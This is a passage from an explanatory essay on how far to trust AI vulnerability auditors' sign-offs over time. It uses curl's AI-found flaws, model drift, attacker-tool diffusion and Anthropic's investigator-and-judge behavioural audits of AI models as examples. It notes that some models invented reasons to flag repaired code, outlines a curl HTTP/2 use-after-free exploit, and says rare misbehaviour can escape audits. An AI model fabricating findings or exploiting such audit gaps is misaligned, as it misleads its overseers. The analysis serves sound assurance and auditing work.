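Models also share false alarms. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes a test in which several models examined FreeBSD code before and after a vulnerability was repaired. All of them recognised the vulnerable version, but GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1, from three different companies, also called the repaired version vulnerable in every run and invented reasons for it. Echo's study may show the same problem. According to IT Business Net's *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026), all three models had agreed on eight of the original findings, and only one of the eight survived the filtering. Some of the other seven may have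 been real behaviour that the project documents, but findings clearly still needed checking even when all three models agreed.

### What a second clean report is worth

Suppose again that an item has a 40% chance of a serious flaw, and that two auditors each have a detection rate of 0.5. A clean report from one of them lowers that chance to 25%. If their misses are independent, both overlook a given flaw a quarter of the time, and two clean reports lower the chance to 14%. With κ = 0.5, which is only an illustrative value, both overlook it 37.5% of the time and the chance falls to 20%, so the second report helps a little under half as much as an independent one would. If they always miss the same flaws, the chance stays at 25% after the second report.

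More often, a newer model from the same family re-audits something that an older one passed. If the newer model has the 71% detection rate that Mythos 5.2 achieved on logic bugs and also finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to 16%, even if the old report was worthless. If the older auditor had a 50% detection rate and its misses were independent of the newer model's, the chance would fall further, to 9%. But if the newer model catches everything that the older one would have caught, the old report adds nothing and the chance stays at 16%.

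Two clean reports from related models should therefore get little or no more trust than one report from the better model, unless someone has measured how often both miss the same flaws. A different developer's model is a more promising second auditor, but Kim and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume its misses are independent. A method that fails for different reasons, such as running the program or checking it against a written specification, can more reasonably be counted as a separate opinion.

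## When a sign-off counts as overturned

When a stronger model reports a serious flaw in something that an older one passed, the report alone is not enough reason to cancel the old sign-off or to doubt the older model's other sign-offs. The flaw could be in code added after the sign-off, or in a part that the older model never examined. It could also be too minor to harm anyone, or it might not exist.

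A later finding overturns a sign-off only if the flaw was present at the time of the sign-off, lay within its stated scope, and is serious enough to matter, and someone other than the new auditor has confirmed it.

### What fails each test

Curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, had a flaw in which empty network packets could make it loop uselessly. Curl's published vulnerability table dates the flaw to version 8.18.0, which came out on 7 January 2026, according to the announcement by curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, *[RELEASE] curl 8.18.0*. The flaw therefore does not count against an audit of version 8.17.0. Financial auditors draw a similar line between facts that existed at the date of their report and later events. Curl's advisories identify the change that introduced each flaw, so it is easy to check whether a flaw existed in the audited version.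 Most organisations would have to search their version history to find out.

In September 2026 curl's developers published ten vulnerabilities, one of which Stenberg's *curl 8.22.0* (2026) assigns to wcurl, a separate companion tool. That flaw would be out of scope if an auditor had signed off only curl and its library, but if the sign-off had just called "curl" safe, its wording would not settle whether wcurl was covered.

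A flaw can also be real and in scope but too minor to overturn a sign-off. The security company AISLE (2026) lists three memory errors in curl that it reported before the June release and that never received a CVE, the public identifier for a vulnerability. If an auditor missed them, that is some evidence about its detection rate for ordinary bugs, but it doesn't overturn a statement that the code has no serious flaw. How serious a flaw is also depends on the relying party. A flaw that occurs only during uploads matters more to a backup service than to someone who only downloads files.

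Reports need independent confirmation because auditors repeat their own mistakes. The three models that called repaired FreeBSD code vulnerable in every run would probably have confirmed their own false reports. A demonstration that makes the program misbehave is much better evidence, though someone still has to decide whether the misbehaviour is a vulnerability.

### Curl and the Mythos scan

Curl's developers have published unusually detailed accounts of what AI auditors found in their code, so we can apply the tests to a real sequence of audits.

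In the eight to ten months before May 2026, AI tools, mainly those of AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI, prompted between 200 and 300 fixes in curl, including fixes for a dozen or more vulnerabilities. AISLE alone counts 29 valid findings and 5 CVEs from its search in autumn 2025. If a tool reports 29 flaws but makes no statement about the rest of the code, it hasn't given a sign-off, so later discoveries show what it missed but don't overturn anything.

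The scan with Anthropic's Claude Mythos differed because its report also described what it had not found. Someone with access to the model ran the scan for the project, and Stenberg received the report on 6 May. The scan covered 178,000 lines in the two directories that hold the program and its library. Several AI subagents read files in parallel, and the main session checked each suspected flaw against the source code.

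The report listed five "Confirmed security vulnerabilities". After several hours of work, curl's security team agreed that one was a vulnerability and rated its severity low. Of the other four, three described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. The report also stated "Zero memory-safety vulnerabilities found" and listed the areas it had covered, including HTTP versions 1 to 3, all login mechanisms, connection reuse and FTP in "full depth".

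Seven weeks later, curl 8.21.0 fixed 18 vulnerabilities, then a record for one release. All 18 were already in version 8.20.0, which came out a week before the scan report. The scan had found one of them. Version 8.22.0 fixed nine more in September, and 8.23.0 fixed 24 on 14 October. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) had announced 22 a week before that release, and Stenberg added two more within days. The developers rated one of the 24 high, the second-highest of their four levels. They had published only two others with that rating since 2021.

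The high-rated flaw is a use-after-free, which means that the program goes on using a piece of memory after giving it up. Stenberg's *A UAF turned RCE* (2026) explains the attack:

1. A user uploads a file of about 135 KB to a hostile server over HTTP/2, a protocol that carries several transfers on one connection.
2. The server pauses the upload, sends part of a reply, and cancels the transfer while keeping the connection open.
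3. Curl cleans up the transfer but keeps a pointer to the memory that described it, and the application then frees that memory.
4. During its final clean-up, curl follows the old pointer, and new data from the server lands in the freed memory. There it can replace the address of a function that curl is about to call, so that the attacker's code runs on the user's computer.

The attacker must know a lot about the user's exact build of curl, so an attempt would most likely just crash the program.

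This flaw meets all four tests for overturning the May report. The Hacker News' *curl Patches HTTP/2 Upload Flaw After PoC Demonstrates Client-Side Code Execution* (2026) reports that it had been in curl since February 2025, 15 months before the scan. HTTP/2 was on the list of covered areas. The developers thought the flaw serious enough to bring the release forward by two weeks. Luna Tong of Anthropic found it with the company's new OSS Scanner, but curl's own security team confirmed it within hours.

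### Which statements in the May report were wrong

Several less serious memory errors were also later found to have been in the code in May. The table uses curl's advisories for June and October, and one from September, *CVE-2026-18924* (2026). A double free is an attempt to release the same memory twice, and an over-read reads data past the end of a buffer.

| Memory error | Fixed in | In curl since | curl's rating | Did the May report list the area as covered? |
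| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Double free in login code (SASL) | June | 8.15.0 | Medium | Yes |
| Use-after-free in HTTP/2 dependency options | June | 7.88.0 | Low | Yes |
| Use-after-free when an application pauses a transfer in a socket callback | June | 8.13.0 | Low | Not by name |
| Use-after-free in HTTP/2 server push | September | 7.44.0 | Low | Yes |
| Use-after-free in HTTP/2 uploads | October | 8.12.0 | High | Yes |
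| Use-after-free following a failed FTP wildcard listing | October | 7.21.0 | Low | Yes |
| Over-read in WebSocket uploads with the GnuTLS encryption library | October | 7.86.0 | Low | Unclear |

The last entry is unclear because the report claimed to cover "all minor protocols", which probably includes WebSocket, but for encryption libraries it mentioned only the code that verifies certificates. The table leaves out two flaws that make curl run out of memory or stack space, because these flaws crash the program without corrupting anything.

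"Zero memory-safety vulnerabilities found" is still true as a record of the search. As a sign-off that the covered areas contained no such vulnerabilities, it was wrong about HTTP/2, FTP and the login code. The double free overturned that sign-off in June for anyone relying on it who treats flaws rated medium as serious, but it stood until October for those who care only about high ratings.

The report's explanation of why the code was clean has held up less well. The report concluded that curl's defences, such as limits on buffer sizes and on every number curl reads from its input, systematically rule out the kinds of bug that reviewers would normally find in so large a codebase. Those defences mostly stop a program from running past the end of a buffer. Six of the seven errors in the table are mistakes about whether a piece of memory is still in use, which a limit on buffer size doesn't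 prevent.

Other statements in the report aren't overturned. A missed flaw in the HTTP/2 code doesn't show that the model never read that code, so the list of covered areas may well be accurate. The report also predicted that a search was unlikely to find anything in the most heavily used code for HTTP/1, encryption and URLs. One of the three memory errors without a CVE was in the URL code, but curl's developers didn't consider it a vulnerability.

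The biggest failure involved connection reuse rather than memory. The report named five vulnerabilities and gave a long list of covered areas, which implied that those areas contained no others. Connection reuse was on the list, but the June release fixed three flaws in which curl reuses a connection that it shouldn't, one of them dating from March 2001. The scan's single confirmed finding can account for at most one of the three.

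### Who found the later flaws

A stronger model may have exposed the weakness of the Mythos scan with the HTTP/2 upload flaw, since OSS Scanner is newer, although Anthropic doesn't seem to say which model it runs. There is little sign that stronger models did so with the June flaws.

AISLE found six of June's 18 vulnerabilities, including all three memory errors in the table. The other finders included a Microsoft security team, a group called AntAISecurityLab and independent researchers. By AISLE's count, researchers found one vulnerability using Anthropic's models and one using OpenAI's, though AISLE is unlikely to know what every independent researcher used. An engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week on curl in cooperation with OpenAI. This work produced 22 issues, one of which curl's team accepted as a vulnerability (Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week*, 12 June 2026).

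AISLE argues that its six CVEs help show that its system, which it sells, "can outperform frontier models at a fraction of the cost". The comparison isn't fair because Mythos got one scan, while AISLE's engineers had been returning to curl since the previous autumn. AISLE's post gives no costs and doesn't name the models behind its results. Its number of findings is easier to trust because curl's developers decide what gets a CVE. In October Stenberg credited AISLE with 35 CVEs over about a year, more than any other group or person had ever found in curl.

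AISLE's own search in autumn 2025 also missed flaws. Four of its six June findings had been in curl since before February 2025. Its tools may have improved between the two searches, or the second may have looked in different places. The amount of searching also rose. AISLE says Stenberg's announcement of the Mythos result in May set off a wave of research, which would explain many of the June findings without any new model.

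Old sign-offs may need review before a better model comes out, because more people searching with existing models can be enough to overturn one. The flaws they find are often old. According to Stenberg's newsletter of 26 June, the median age of curl's reported vulnerabilities was still over six years after the June release, so most of them had been there for earlier auditors to find.

### When the new auditor is wrong

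OSS Scanner is a service in which Anthropic scans important open-source projects and sends the developers its findings. Curl joined in late October. On 5 November the developers received an email announcing 45 security vulnerabilities, of which the scanner rated one medium and 44 low. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings |
| --- | --- |
| Vulnerability (all rated low) | 5 |
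| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Plainly wrong | 1 |

In the plainly wrong finding, curl was already doing the right thing, and the scanner's recommended change would have created the vulnerability the scanner had warned about.

In 41 of the 45 cases the scanner had found something that needed fixing, so it was good at finding mistakes in the code, but it was bad at telling which of them were vulnerabilities. Many of the reports came with a reproducer, a small test that triggers the problem. A reproducer shows that the program misbehaves, but not that an attacker could gain anything.

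A false reversal happens when an organisation cancels an old sign-off because of a finding that fails one of the four tests. False reversals also distort estimates of the old auditor's ability. Suppose an old auditor reported five flaws in a program, and a new one examines the same version, finds those five and claims 45 more. The old auditor seems to have found 5 of 50 flaws, or 10%. If only five of the 45 new claims are real, it found 5 of 10, or 50%. Counting the 40 false claims would make its clean reports look almost worthless.

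Curl's verdicts depend on what its developers count as a vulnerability, and they had just changed their criteria. Stenberg's *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), published on 20 October, describes maintainers close to their limit because of the number of reports. From 26 October, they wanted researchers to submit low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public so that more people could help. Stenberg also planned to reject more reports about odd combinations of options that no real application would use. By November, the team was classing more of these as ordinary bugs.

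Ordinary bugs made up 80% of the OSS Scanner findings, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl received earlier in the year. Stenberg thinks the scanner was too eager to call things vulnerabilities, but he also says to keep the stricter standard in mind. Nobody can separate the two effects using the published numbers alone. That would require grading a sample of the earlier reports under the November standard.

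The change could even make an old audit look better. An application can trigger June's use-after-free in the HTTP/2 dependency options only by using an option that curl's *CVE-2026-10536* describes as extremely rarely used. Under the November standard, the team might well call this an ordinary bug. The May scan would then count as having missed one fewer vulnerability, although neither the code nor the scan had changed. An organisation comparing two auditors should therefore grade both sets of findings by the same written standard.

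It also can't compare auditors by the number of vulnerabilities they claim. In September AISLE gave curl's developers 160 problems that it had already marked as not vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg's newsletter of 25 September. If AISLE had used the label "vulnerability" as freely as OSS Scanner did, it might have reported many of those 160 as vulnerabilities.

The people who confirm findings have an interest in the outcome. Every confirmed vulnerability means more work for curl's maintainers, who must write an advisory and often repair several older versions, while the finder gains a CVE to show customers or employers. The CVE system provides some check, because a finder can appeal if a project refuses to recognise a vulnerability. The first decision in such a dispute involving curl, in June 2026, upheld the project's refusal. Stenberg was happy with the outcome but found the process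 opaque. Curl's public reports are another check, because anyone can now dispute a rating.

While an organisation waits for confirmation, it can mark the old sign-off as disputed, rather than sound or overturned, and take easy precautions. For the upload flaw, the curl project advised people who couldn't update to stop using HTTP/2. An organisation could do the same in response to a plausible report, and switch HTTP/2 back on if the report turned out to be wrong.

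### Reasonable then, unreliable now

When a flaw is confirmed, people easily confuse whether the old audit was reasonable for its time with whether anyone should rely on it now.

By the standards of May 2026, the Mythos scan was a reasonable audit. It used one of the strongest models then available, and its report described the method, including that it used no automated analysis tools. The upload flaw had already gone undetected through 15 months of automated testing, human review and searches by other AI tools. Stenberg didn't treat the report as proof that curl was safe, and he expected people to find more flaws.

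The scan still deserves some criticism for relying on reading the code. Curl's advisory for the June dependency flaw says that standard memory-checking tools report the error when the program runs, although someone would first have had to try the rare sequence of calls that triggers it. The report also presented its clean result as a sign of curl's quality, even though a weak search would have produced the same result.

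None of this affects whether the scan can be relied on now. Anyone still running curl 8.20.0 should disregard the scan's clean result for HTTP/2, however careful the work was. The upload flaw is less of a concern on Debian 12, because its version of curl doesn't contain the faulty code. Conversely, a sign-off can stand even though no audit took place. If a model refuses to check some code and somebody logs the refusal as a clean report, no later finding will overturn that report as long as the code is sound.

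Whether the audit was reasonable matters for deciding whom to blame and whether to hire the auditor again. It matters much less for deciding how far to trust the auditor's other sign-offs, which depends on its detection rate. If no model of the time could have found a flaw, missing it was excusable, but the auditor probably missed similar flaws elsewhere. A careless mistake may cast less doubt on the other sign-offs. If a crash made the auditor skip one directory, for example, the organisation only needs to look for other audits with the same fault.

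A single overturned sign-off is also not very surprising. In the example of the 1,000 code changes, 200 of the 800 clean reports were wrong even though the auditor was working as expected. Finding one wrong report is therefore little reason to think worse of the auditor, but finding 300 among the 800 would be.

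## Why assurances lose value over time

An assurance can lose value over time even if nobody overturns it. This loss, called assurance decay, can happen because the code has changed since the audit, attackers have gained better tools, or people have learned that the auditor finds far fewer flaws than they thought.

Suppose again that a clean report lowers an item's chance of a serious flaw from 40% to 25%. If the developers later add code that has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw, the chance that the item has at least one rises to 32.5%, although the old code is as safe as before. If attackers get better tools instead, the chance of a flaw stays at 25%, but a flaw is more likely to do harm. If the attackers' chance of finding and using a flaw, if there is one, rises from 4% to 40%, the risk of a successful attack rises from 1% to 10%.

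Now suppose the auditor's detection rate turns out to be 0.1 instead of the assumed 0.5. The chance of a flaw was then 37.5% from the day of the clean report, and only people's knowledge of the auditor has changed.

New code needs its own audit, together with any old code it interacts with. Better attack tools are a reason to search the whole item again with tools at least as good, or to make it harder for attackers to reach. A weak auditor is a reason to discount everything it passed, however recently. This problem is separate from ageing, so it gives no reason to re-audit the oldest sign-offs first. Running the same auditor again would help only with the new code, and not very much.

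### When the audited thing changes

Changes to ordinary software are easy to see. A sign-off for curl 8.17.0 still applies to that version years later, and anyone who has moved to 8.18.0 can list what is new. Changes are much harder to see when a supplier runs the audited system and can change it without telling the customer, as AI model providers can.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) examined how long an audit of such a model remains true. The test case was a tool for venture-capital funds in which a language model read a start-up's pitch and a short profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. Facchini kept the pitch the same and varied the founder's name and university to see whether the model favoured some founders over others. He ran the test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making 248,400 calls in total to models from five providers.

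The first round covered four models. A year later, Google had shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, Mistral had retired Mistral Large 2411, and Together AI, through which Facchini had accessed DeepSeek-V3.1, no longer offered that model. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name, and it gave different results. In 2025 it had invested 0.47 standard deviations more in founders from elite universities, and this advantage had shrunk to 0.37. An advantage of 0.30 for founders with French names had disappeared.

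The evidence that GPT-4.1 changed is fairly good but not overwhelming. Facchini measured nine effects, and together they differed significantly between the two years. With only 36 founder names in the test, no single effect passed the strictest check. Repeating the September 2026 test five weeks later gave much the same results, so chance variation between runs probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

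Facchini distinguishes two ways in which an audited model can change. In version drift, the provider keeps the same model but changes how it runs, such as its infrastructure, safety filters or default settings. In product drift, the provider replaces or removes the model. On 8 October 2026, for example, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced the switch in its changelog, but nothing in the model's replies revealed it.

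An auditor can usually look up the date of product drift, but mostly can't do so for version drift. OpenAI states in its documentation that it changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year and that these changes can affect a model's output, but it doesn't list the dates. Nobody outside the company can tell which kind of drift affected GPT-4.1, because the outputs would look the same either way.

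Some of the first audit's findings lasted. The advantage for elite universities appeared in all 16 runs on the original pitch, across every provider and both generations of models. An auditor's claim that these models favour elite graduates would still be true, but a certified size for the effect would no longer be accurate.

Repeating the old test can mislead too. Among the founders that DeepSeek's models chose to fund, elite founders' advantage in funding amount fell from about €30,400 with the 2025 model to €9,400 with its successor. But elite founders' lead in funding rates grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. Someone who repeated a test of amounts alone would have concluded that the bias had shrunk.

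Customers can't rely on a warning before a model changes. Facchini compared the notice that providers promise before retiring a generally available model with the notice they gave for the models in the study:

| Provider | Promised notice | Notice given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Google | None for stable versions | 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
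| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Only a removal date for DeepSeek-V3.1 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | None yet, as Claude Fable 5.1 is still in service |

OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, though the company gave no reason in this case. The promises are in documentation that providers can edit at any time, and none of the contracts guarantees that a model will stay the same.

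A New York City rule assumes much more stability. Since July 2023, employers have had to commission an independent bias audit of the AI tools they use in hiring, and they can rely on the result for up to a year. None of Facchini's four original audits would have described a model in service for that long. The comparison is indirect, since the tool in the study chose investments and the city's rule covers hiring. A year may also be reasonable for an employer that runs its own copy of a model and decides when to replace it, but an employer that rents a model can't be sure the provider will keep it in service that long.

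Retirement causes another problem when the retired model was an auditor. Its old sign-offs haven't changed, but nobody can run it on code with known flaws to measure its detection rate. An organisation that may want that rate later has to measure it while the model is still available.

### When the code changes and the auditor doesn't

A tool that performed well on code from 2019 may do worse on code from 2025, which uses newer language features, build systems and libraries. If it does, its new sign-offs are less valuable, though those on the old code are unaffected. An organisation that still relies on the 2019 test results won't notice the change.

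*Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (Tang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) looked for this effect in CodeQL, Infer and Semgrep, three tools that search code for vulnerabilities without running it. The study ran three releases of CodeQL, three of Infer and one of Semgrep on 20,000 snapshots of C and C++ projects, with 1,000 vulnerable and 1,000 repaired snapshots for each year from 2016 to 2025.

Their main score, F1, combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged snapshots that are vulnerable. Recall, a kind of detection rate, is the share of vulnerable snapshots that the tool flags.

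F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

CodeQL's 2026 release flagged 20.7% of the vulnerable snapshots (its recall), and 49.2% of the snapshots it flagged were vulnerable (its precision), so its F1 score was 0.29. A perfect tool scores 1, and a tool with very low precision or recall scores close to 0.

The 2016 and 2025 code samples come from different projects, so comparing a tool's scores on them directly would be misleading. Tang and colleagues therefore matched the samples by project. For each of the 45 possible pairs of years, they kept only the projects that had both vulnerable and repaired snapshots in both years. From each project they drew equal numbers of each kind of snapshot for each year, then repeated the draw 100 times and averaged the results.

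CodeQL's 2024 release scored lower on the later code at every gap:

| Years between the two samples | Average loss in F1 | Pairs of years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.033 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.050 | 8 |
| 3 | 0.073 | 7 |
| 4 | 0.105 | 6 |
| 5 | 0.138 | 5 |
| 6 | 0.045 | 4 |
| 7 | 0.084 | 3 |
| 8 | 0.122 | 2 |
| 9 | 0.162 | 1 |

The loss grows steadily over the first five rows, but at six years it is only a third of the loss at five. An extra year of change can't plausibly have made the code easier to check, so the dip more likely comes from which years and projects happened to be in each comparison. The figure for nine years rests on a single pair of years with 12 projects, and Tang and colleagues draw no conclusion from it. Two releases of Infer did better on the later code at every gap. For these reasons, Tang and colleagues reject the idea that a tool loses a fixed amount of F1 per year.

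It is also unclear how much of CodeQL's loss is due to ageing. Many of the comparisons use code written before the 2024 release, so they show that the tool's performance varies with the year the code was written, not that it declined after release. The 2024 release also read code without building it first, unlike the 2021 release, and this may explain part of the loss.

A more serious problem in the same data has little to do with time. CodeQL's 2024 release flagged 13.1% of the vulnerable snapshots and 13.0% of the repaired ones, so its silence carried almost no information. If a snapshot had a 40% chance of being vulnerable before the scan, it still had a 40% chance after the tool reported nothing. The other tools were not much better. Tang and colleagues also calculated AUROC, the probability that a random vulnerable snapshot gets more warnings than a random repaired one, with ties counting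 as half. Guessing would score 0.5, and the seven versions scored between 0.495 and 0.526. (As in SecPRBench, repaired code can contain other flaws, so the test is somewhat harsh.)

A tool that never detected a flaw can look as if it has become worse at detecting it. On HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic, CodeQL's 2021 release seemed to drop from a perfect score on 2019 code to zero on 2023 code. But its warnings on the 2019 code were in a different file from the one the developers repaired, so it probably hadn't found the flaw in the 2019 code either. A tool's success status can also be misleading. All 20,000 Semgrep runs ended with a success status, but 15,765 of them had hit parsing problems or timeouts, and 113 had scanned no files.

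Installing a newer release may not fix these problems, even if they look like the effects of age. The 2026 release of CodeQL flagged 20.7% of vulnerable snapshots, up from 7.1% for the 2021 release, which more than doubled its F1. But it also flagged 21.3% of repaired snapshots, up from 7.5%, so it was no better at telling vulnerable code from repaired code.

### When attackers get better at searching

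Audits miss flaws, and most of those do no harm until somebody finds them. An auditor's assurance about attackers therefore holds only while they can't search better than the auditor did.

Suppose a program had four serious flaws, and the auditor found two, which the developers fixed. If the attackers' tools can find only flaws that the auditor could also find, they will miss the other two. Then the attackers get a tool that finds 70% of all flaws, including every flaw the auditor could find. On average it would have found 2.8 of the original four. Two of those are already fixed, so it can find an average of 0.8 of the remaining two. The sign-off now protects less, even though the program hasn't changed.

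Real protection is weaker than this from the start, because a worse tool can find flaws that a better one misses. If a tool with a detection rate of 0.3 misses flaws independently of the auditor, it will find an average of 0.6 of the two remaining flaws. Some independence is realistic, since GLM-5.3 found valid issues in Echo's comparison that two more expensive models had missed. Attackers can also work on one program for as long as they like, and they may need only one flaw.

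An auditor's lead over attackers can be short. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, says that Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and that it was a step up from earlier ones. Anthropic at first gave it only to selected defenders. The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had specifically trained it to find vulnerabilities. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai spent two weeks testing the model's safety with vetted partners, then released the weights, the files that let anyone run it. Attackers could therefore download a model of this kind a little under five months after Anthropic's announcement.

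*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) concludes that GLM-5.3 has strong attack capabilities like those of Mythos Preview, but no meaningful safeguards against misuse. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), the paper reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of trials on one difficult test, compared with 6% for Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.6 and the previous GLM model never succeeded. Defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software during the months when only they had it. Software that nobody examined in that period did not benefit from the head start.

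Anthropic has an interest in portraying GLM-5.3 as dangerous because it sells competing models, but government testers found similar gaps between earlier models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the best downloadable models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable in this field as Opus 4.6, released that February.

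If Opus 4.6 audited an open-source program in February, its developers had a lead of about four months before anyone could download a comparable model. The lead may last longer for private code, because attackers may not have the source. An audit by a downloadable model gives no lead, because attackers can run the same model on the same day.

Better tools don't necessarily lead to attacks at once. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation on 6 October that, more than a month after Z.ai released the model's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. But that was early, and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used.

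Software maintainers had noticed more searching for flaws by then. Willison relays Nick Craig-Wood's account that rclone, the file-copying program he maintains, received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month in the summer of 2026. About three-quarters of the recent reports contained something that needed attention. Anil Madhavapeddy, who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, saw automated probes of a website about ten minutes after developers shared a fix for discussion. An old sign-off can therefore lose value within minutes for anyone still running the unrepaired version.

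After an outside researcher reported problems in Datasette, Willison's tool for publishing data, he and a colleague audited it with three recent models and found some very subtle bugs. They spent almost a week on the fixes and plan to make such audits part of all future development.

### Do assurances have a half-life?

It would be convenient if assurances had a half-life, like radioactive material. If an assurance was worth A₀ on the day of the audit and has a half-life of h months, its value after t months would be

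A(t) = A₀ × 2^(−t/h)

An organisation could estimate h once and then work out the value of any sign-off from its date.

The trouble is that this formula takes away the same proportion every month, whatever happens. If nobody changes the code and attackers get no better at searching, a sign-off is worth as much in June as it was in May. A more realistic curve stays flat between events and drops when one occurs. If the first event removes a share s₁ of the value, the second s₂ and so on, then after n events

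A(t) = A₀ × (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) … (1 − sₙ)

The four models in Facchini's first audit show how different the two curves can be. For exactly eight months, all four remained available. Three of them then disappeared within 18 days, between 14 May and 1 June 2026. An exponential curve that correctly gives one survivor out of four after a year has a half-life of six months. At eight months it would predict that only 40% were left, when all of them were, and it would miss the sudden drop that followed. (GPT-4.1 also changed at some unknown point in the year, which a count of available models leaves out.)

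Attack capability also grows unevenly. AISI reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, brought some of the largest jumps since it began testing in 2023. A smooth curve fitted to the preceding months would have overstated how safe it was to rely on old assurances in May.

Learning that an auditor was weak means that A₀ was too high, so the organisation has to redraw the whole curve from the day of the audit rather than add another drop. This matters when it reviews decisions it has made since then, such as skipping a human review because of the clean report.

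An exponential curve can still describe a large collection of sign-offs. Suppose an organisation has a thousand of them on unrelated programs, and changes that void a sign-off hit each program at random, μ times a year on average. After t years, the share still valid is e^(−μt), which has a half-life of 0.69/μ years. Each sign-off loses its value all at once, but they do so at different times, so the total falls smoothly. The curve predicts roughly how many sign-offs have lapsed, but not which ones. It fails when one event affects all the programs together, such as a new model that improves attackers' chances against all thousand in the same week. The total then drops suddenly.

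A calendar expiry date is most useful when customers can't see the events that would invalidate an assurance, as in version drift. Suppose a provider changes how it runs a model three times a year on average, consistent with OpenAI's "a few times a year", without giving dates. If the changes come at random, the chance of a year without one is e⁻³, or 5%. To be 90% sure that there has been no change since the last audit, a customer would have to repeat the audit every 13 days.

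That is probably too strict, because many such changes won't affect what the audit measured. Facchini could compare five models with themselves after five weeks, and three showed no reliable change. If only one change in ten matters, the interval grows from 13 days to about four months. Customers rarely know how often changes happen or what share of them matter, so any date they choose will be partly a guess, but choosing one is still better than waiting for an announcement that may never come.

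Dates also make sense for a codebase that changes constantly. If engineers merge dozens of small changes a day, nobody can reconsider the sign-off after each one, and each change lowers the sign-off's value by little enough that a smooth curve fits well. For a system that attackers can easily reach, AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months gives a rough planning date. By then, attackers can probably download a model as good as the one that did the audit, unless progress speeds up again.

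Most organisations will want to use both dates and events to decide when an assurance should be reviewed or expire. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) calls for expiry conditions that specify what kinds of change invalidate a claim, which signals count as a warning and how much to test again. *R-BED* (2026) proposes a register that records the exact configuration behind each piece of evidence, a review date, an optional hard expiry date and the changes that would invalidate the evidence. Some changes need only a note in the register, while others require a new test or a person to confirm that the evidence still holds. The review date is meant to catch changes that nobody noticed. If a provider replaces the model two weeks after the audit and the customer knows about it, the customer should stop relying on the result that day, even if the review date is eleven months away.

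## When the thing signed off is itself an AI model

When Anthropic releases a model, it also publishes a system card describing the tests it ran on the model beforehand. Other AI models carry out much of that testing, so businesses that build on the new model rely on verdicts that older models helped reach. A stronger auditor may later cast doubt on those verdicts too.

### How one model audits another

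In its broadest test, the automated behavioural audit, Anthropic has one model try to provoke bad behaviour in another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, describes the procedure:

1. People write most of a list of about 1,600 scenarios, which range from attempts at misuse to routine work.
2. An investigator model acts out a scenario with the target. It plays the user, writes the target's standing instructions, makes up the results of any tools, and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. In some sessions the target gets real tools on an isolated computer.
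3. A judge model reviews what the target did and scores it on several dozen kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving the user or acting without a required approval.
4. Anthropic averages the scores over about 3,200 sessions and compares the target with earlier models.

The judge scores nearly every session on every kind of behaviour, so a chat about personal finance also counts towards the average for political propaganda. Anthropic warns that the scores are therefore useful mainly for comparing models. The audit can support a claim that Opus 5 behaves better than its predecessor, but a low average doesn't show that Opus 5 has no serious flaw.

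Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic published in October 2025, lets anyone run a similar audit. The user supplies short scenario descriptions, an auditor model turns them into conversations, and a judge model scores the results. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the auditor and Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. They ran each of Petri's 106 default scenarios three times, with up to 15 turns per conversation.

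Rare behaviour can escape even a large audit. If a model does something dangerous in one session out of 10,000, an audit of 3,200 sessions has a 73% chance of missing it, even with a perfect judge. Anthropic accepts in its September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (one model with different safeguards) that no feasible number of sessions could characterise some rare behaviours well.

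### What changed between July and September

To discount an auditor's old results, people first have to know which auditor produced them. Anthropic names the models in both cards:

| | July card (Opus 5) | September card (Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investigators | Helpful-only Opus 4.8 and "Mythos" | Mythos 5 and helpful-only Mythos 5 |
| Judge | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5 |
| Scenarios | About 1,600 | About 2,100 |
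| Sessions per model | About 3,200 | About 4,100 |

A helpful-only model has had little training to refuse harmful requests, so it more readily plays a criminal. Anthropic gives no version number for the July "Mythos" investigator.

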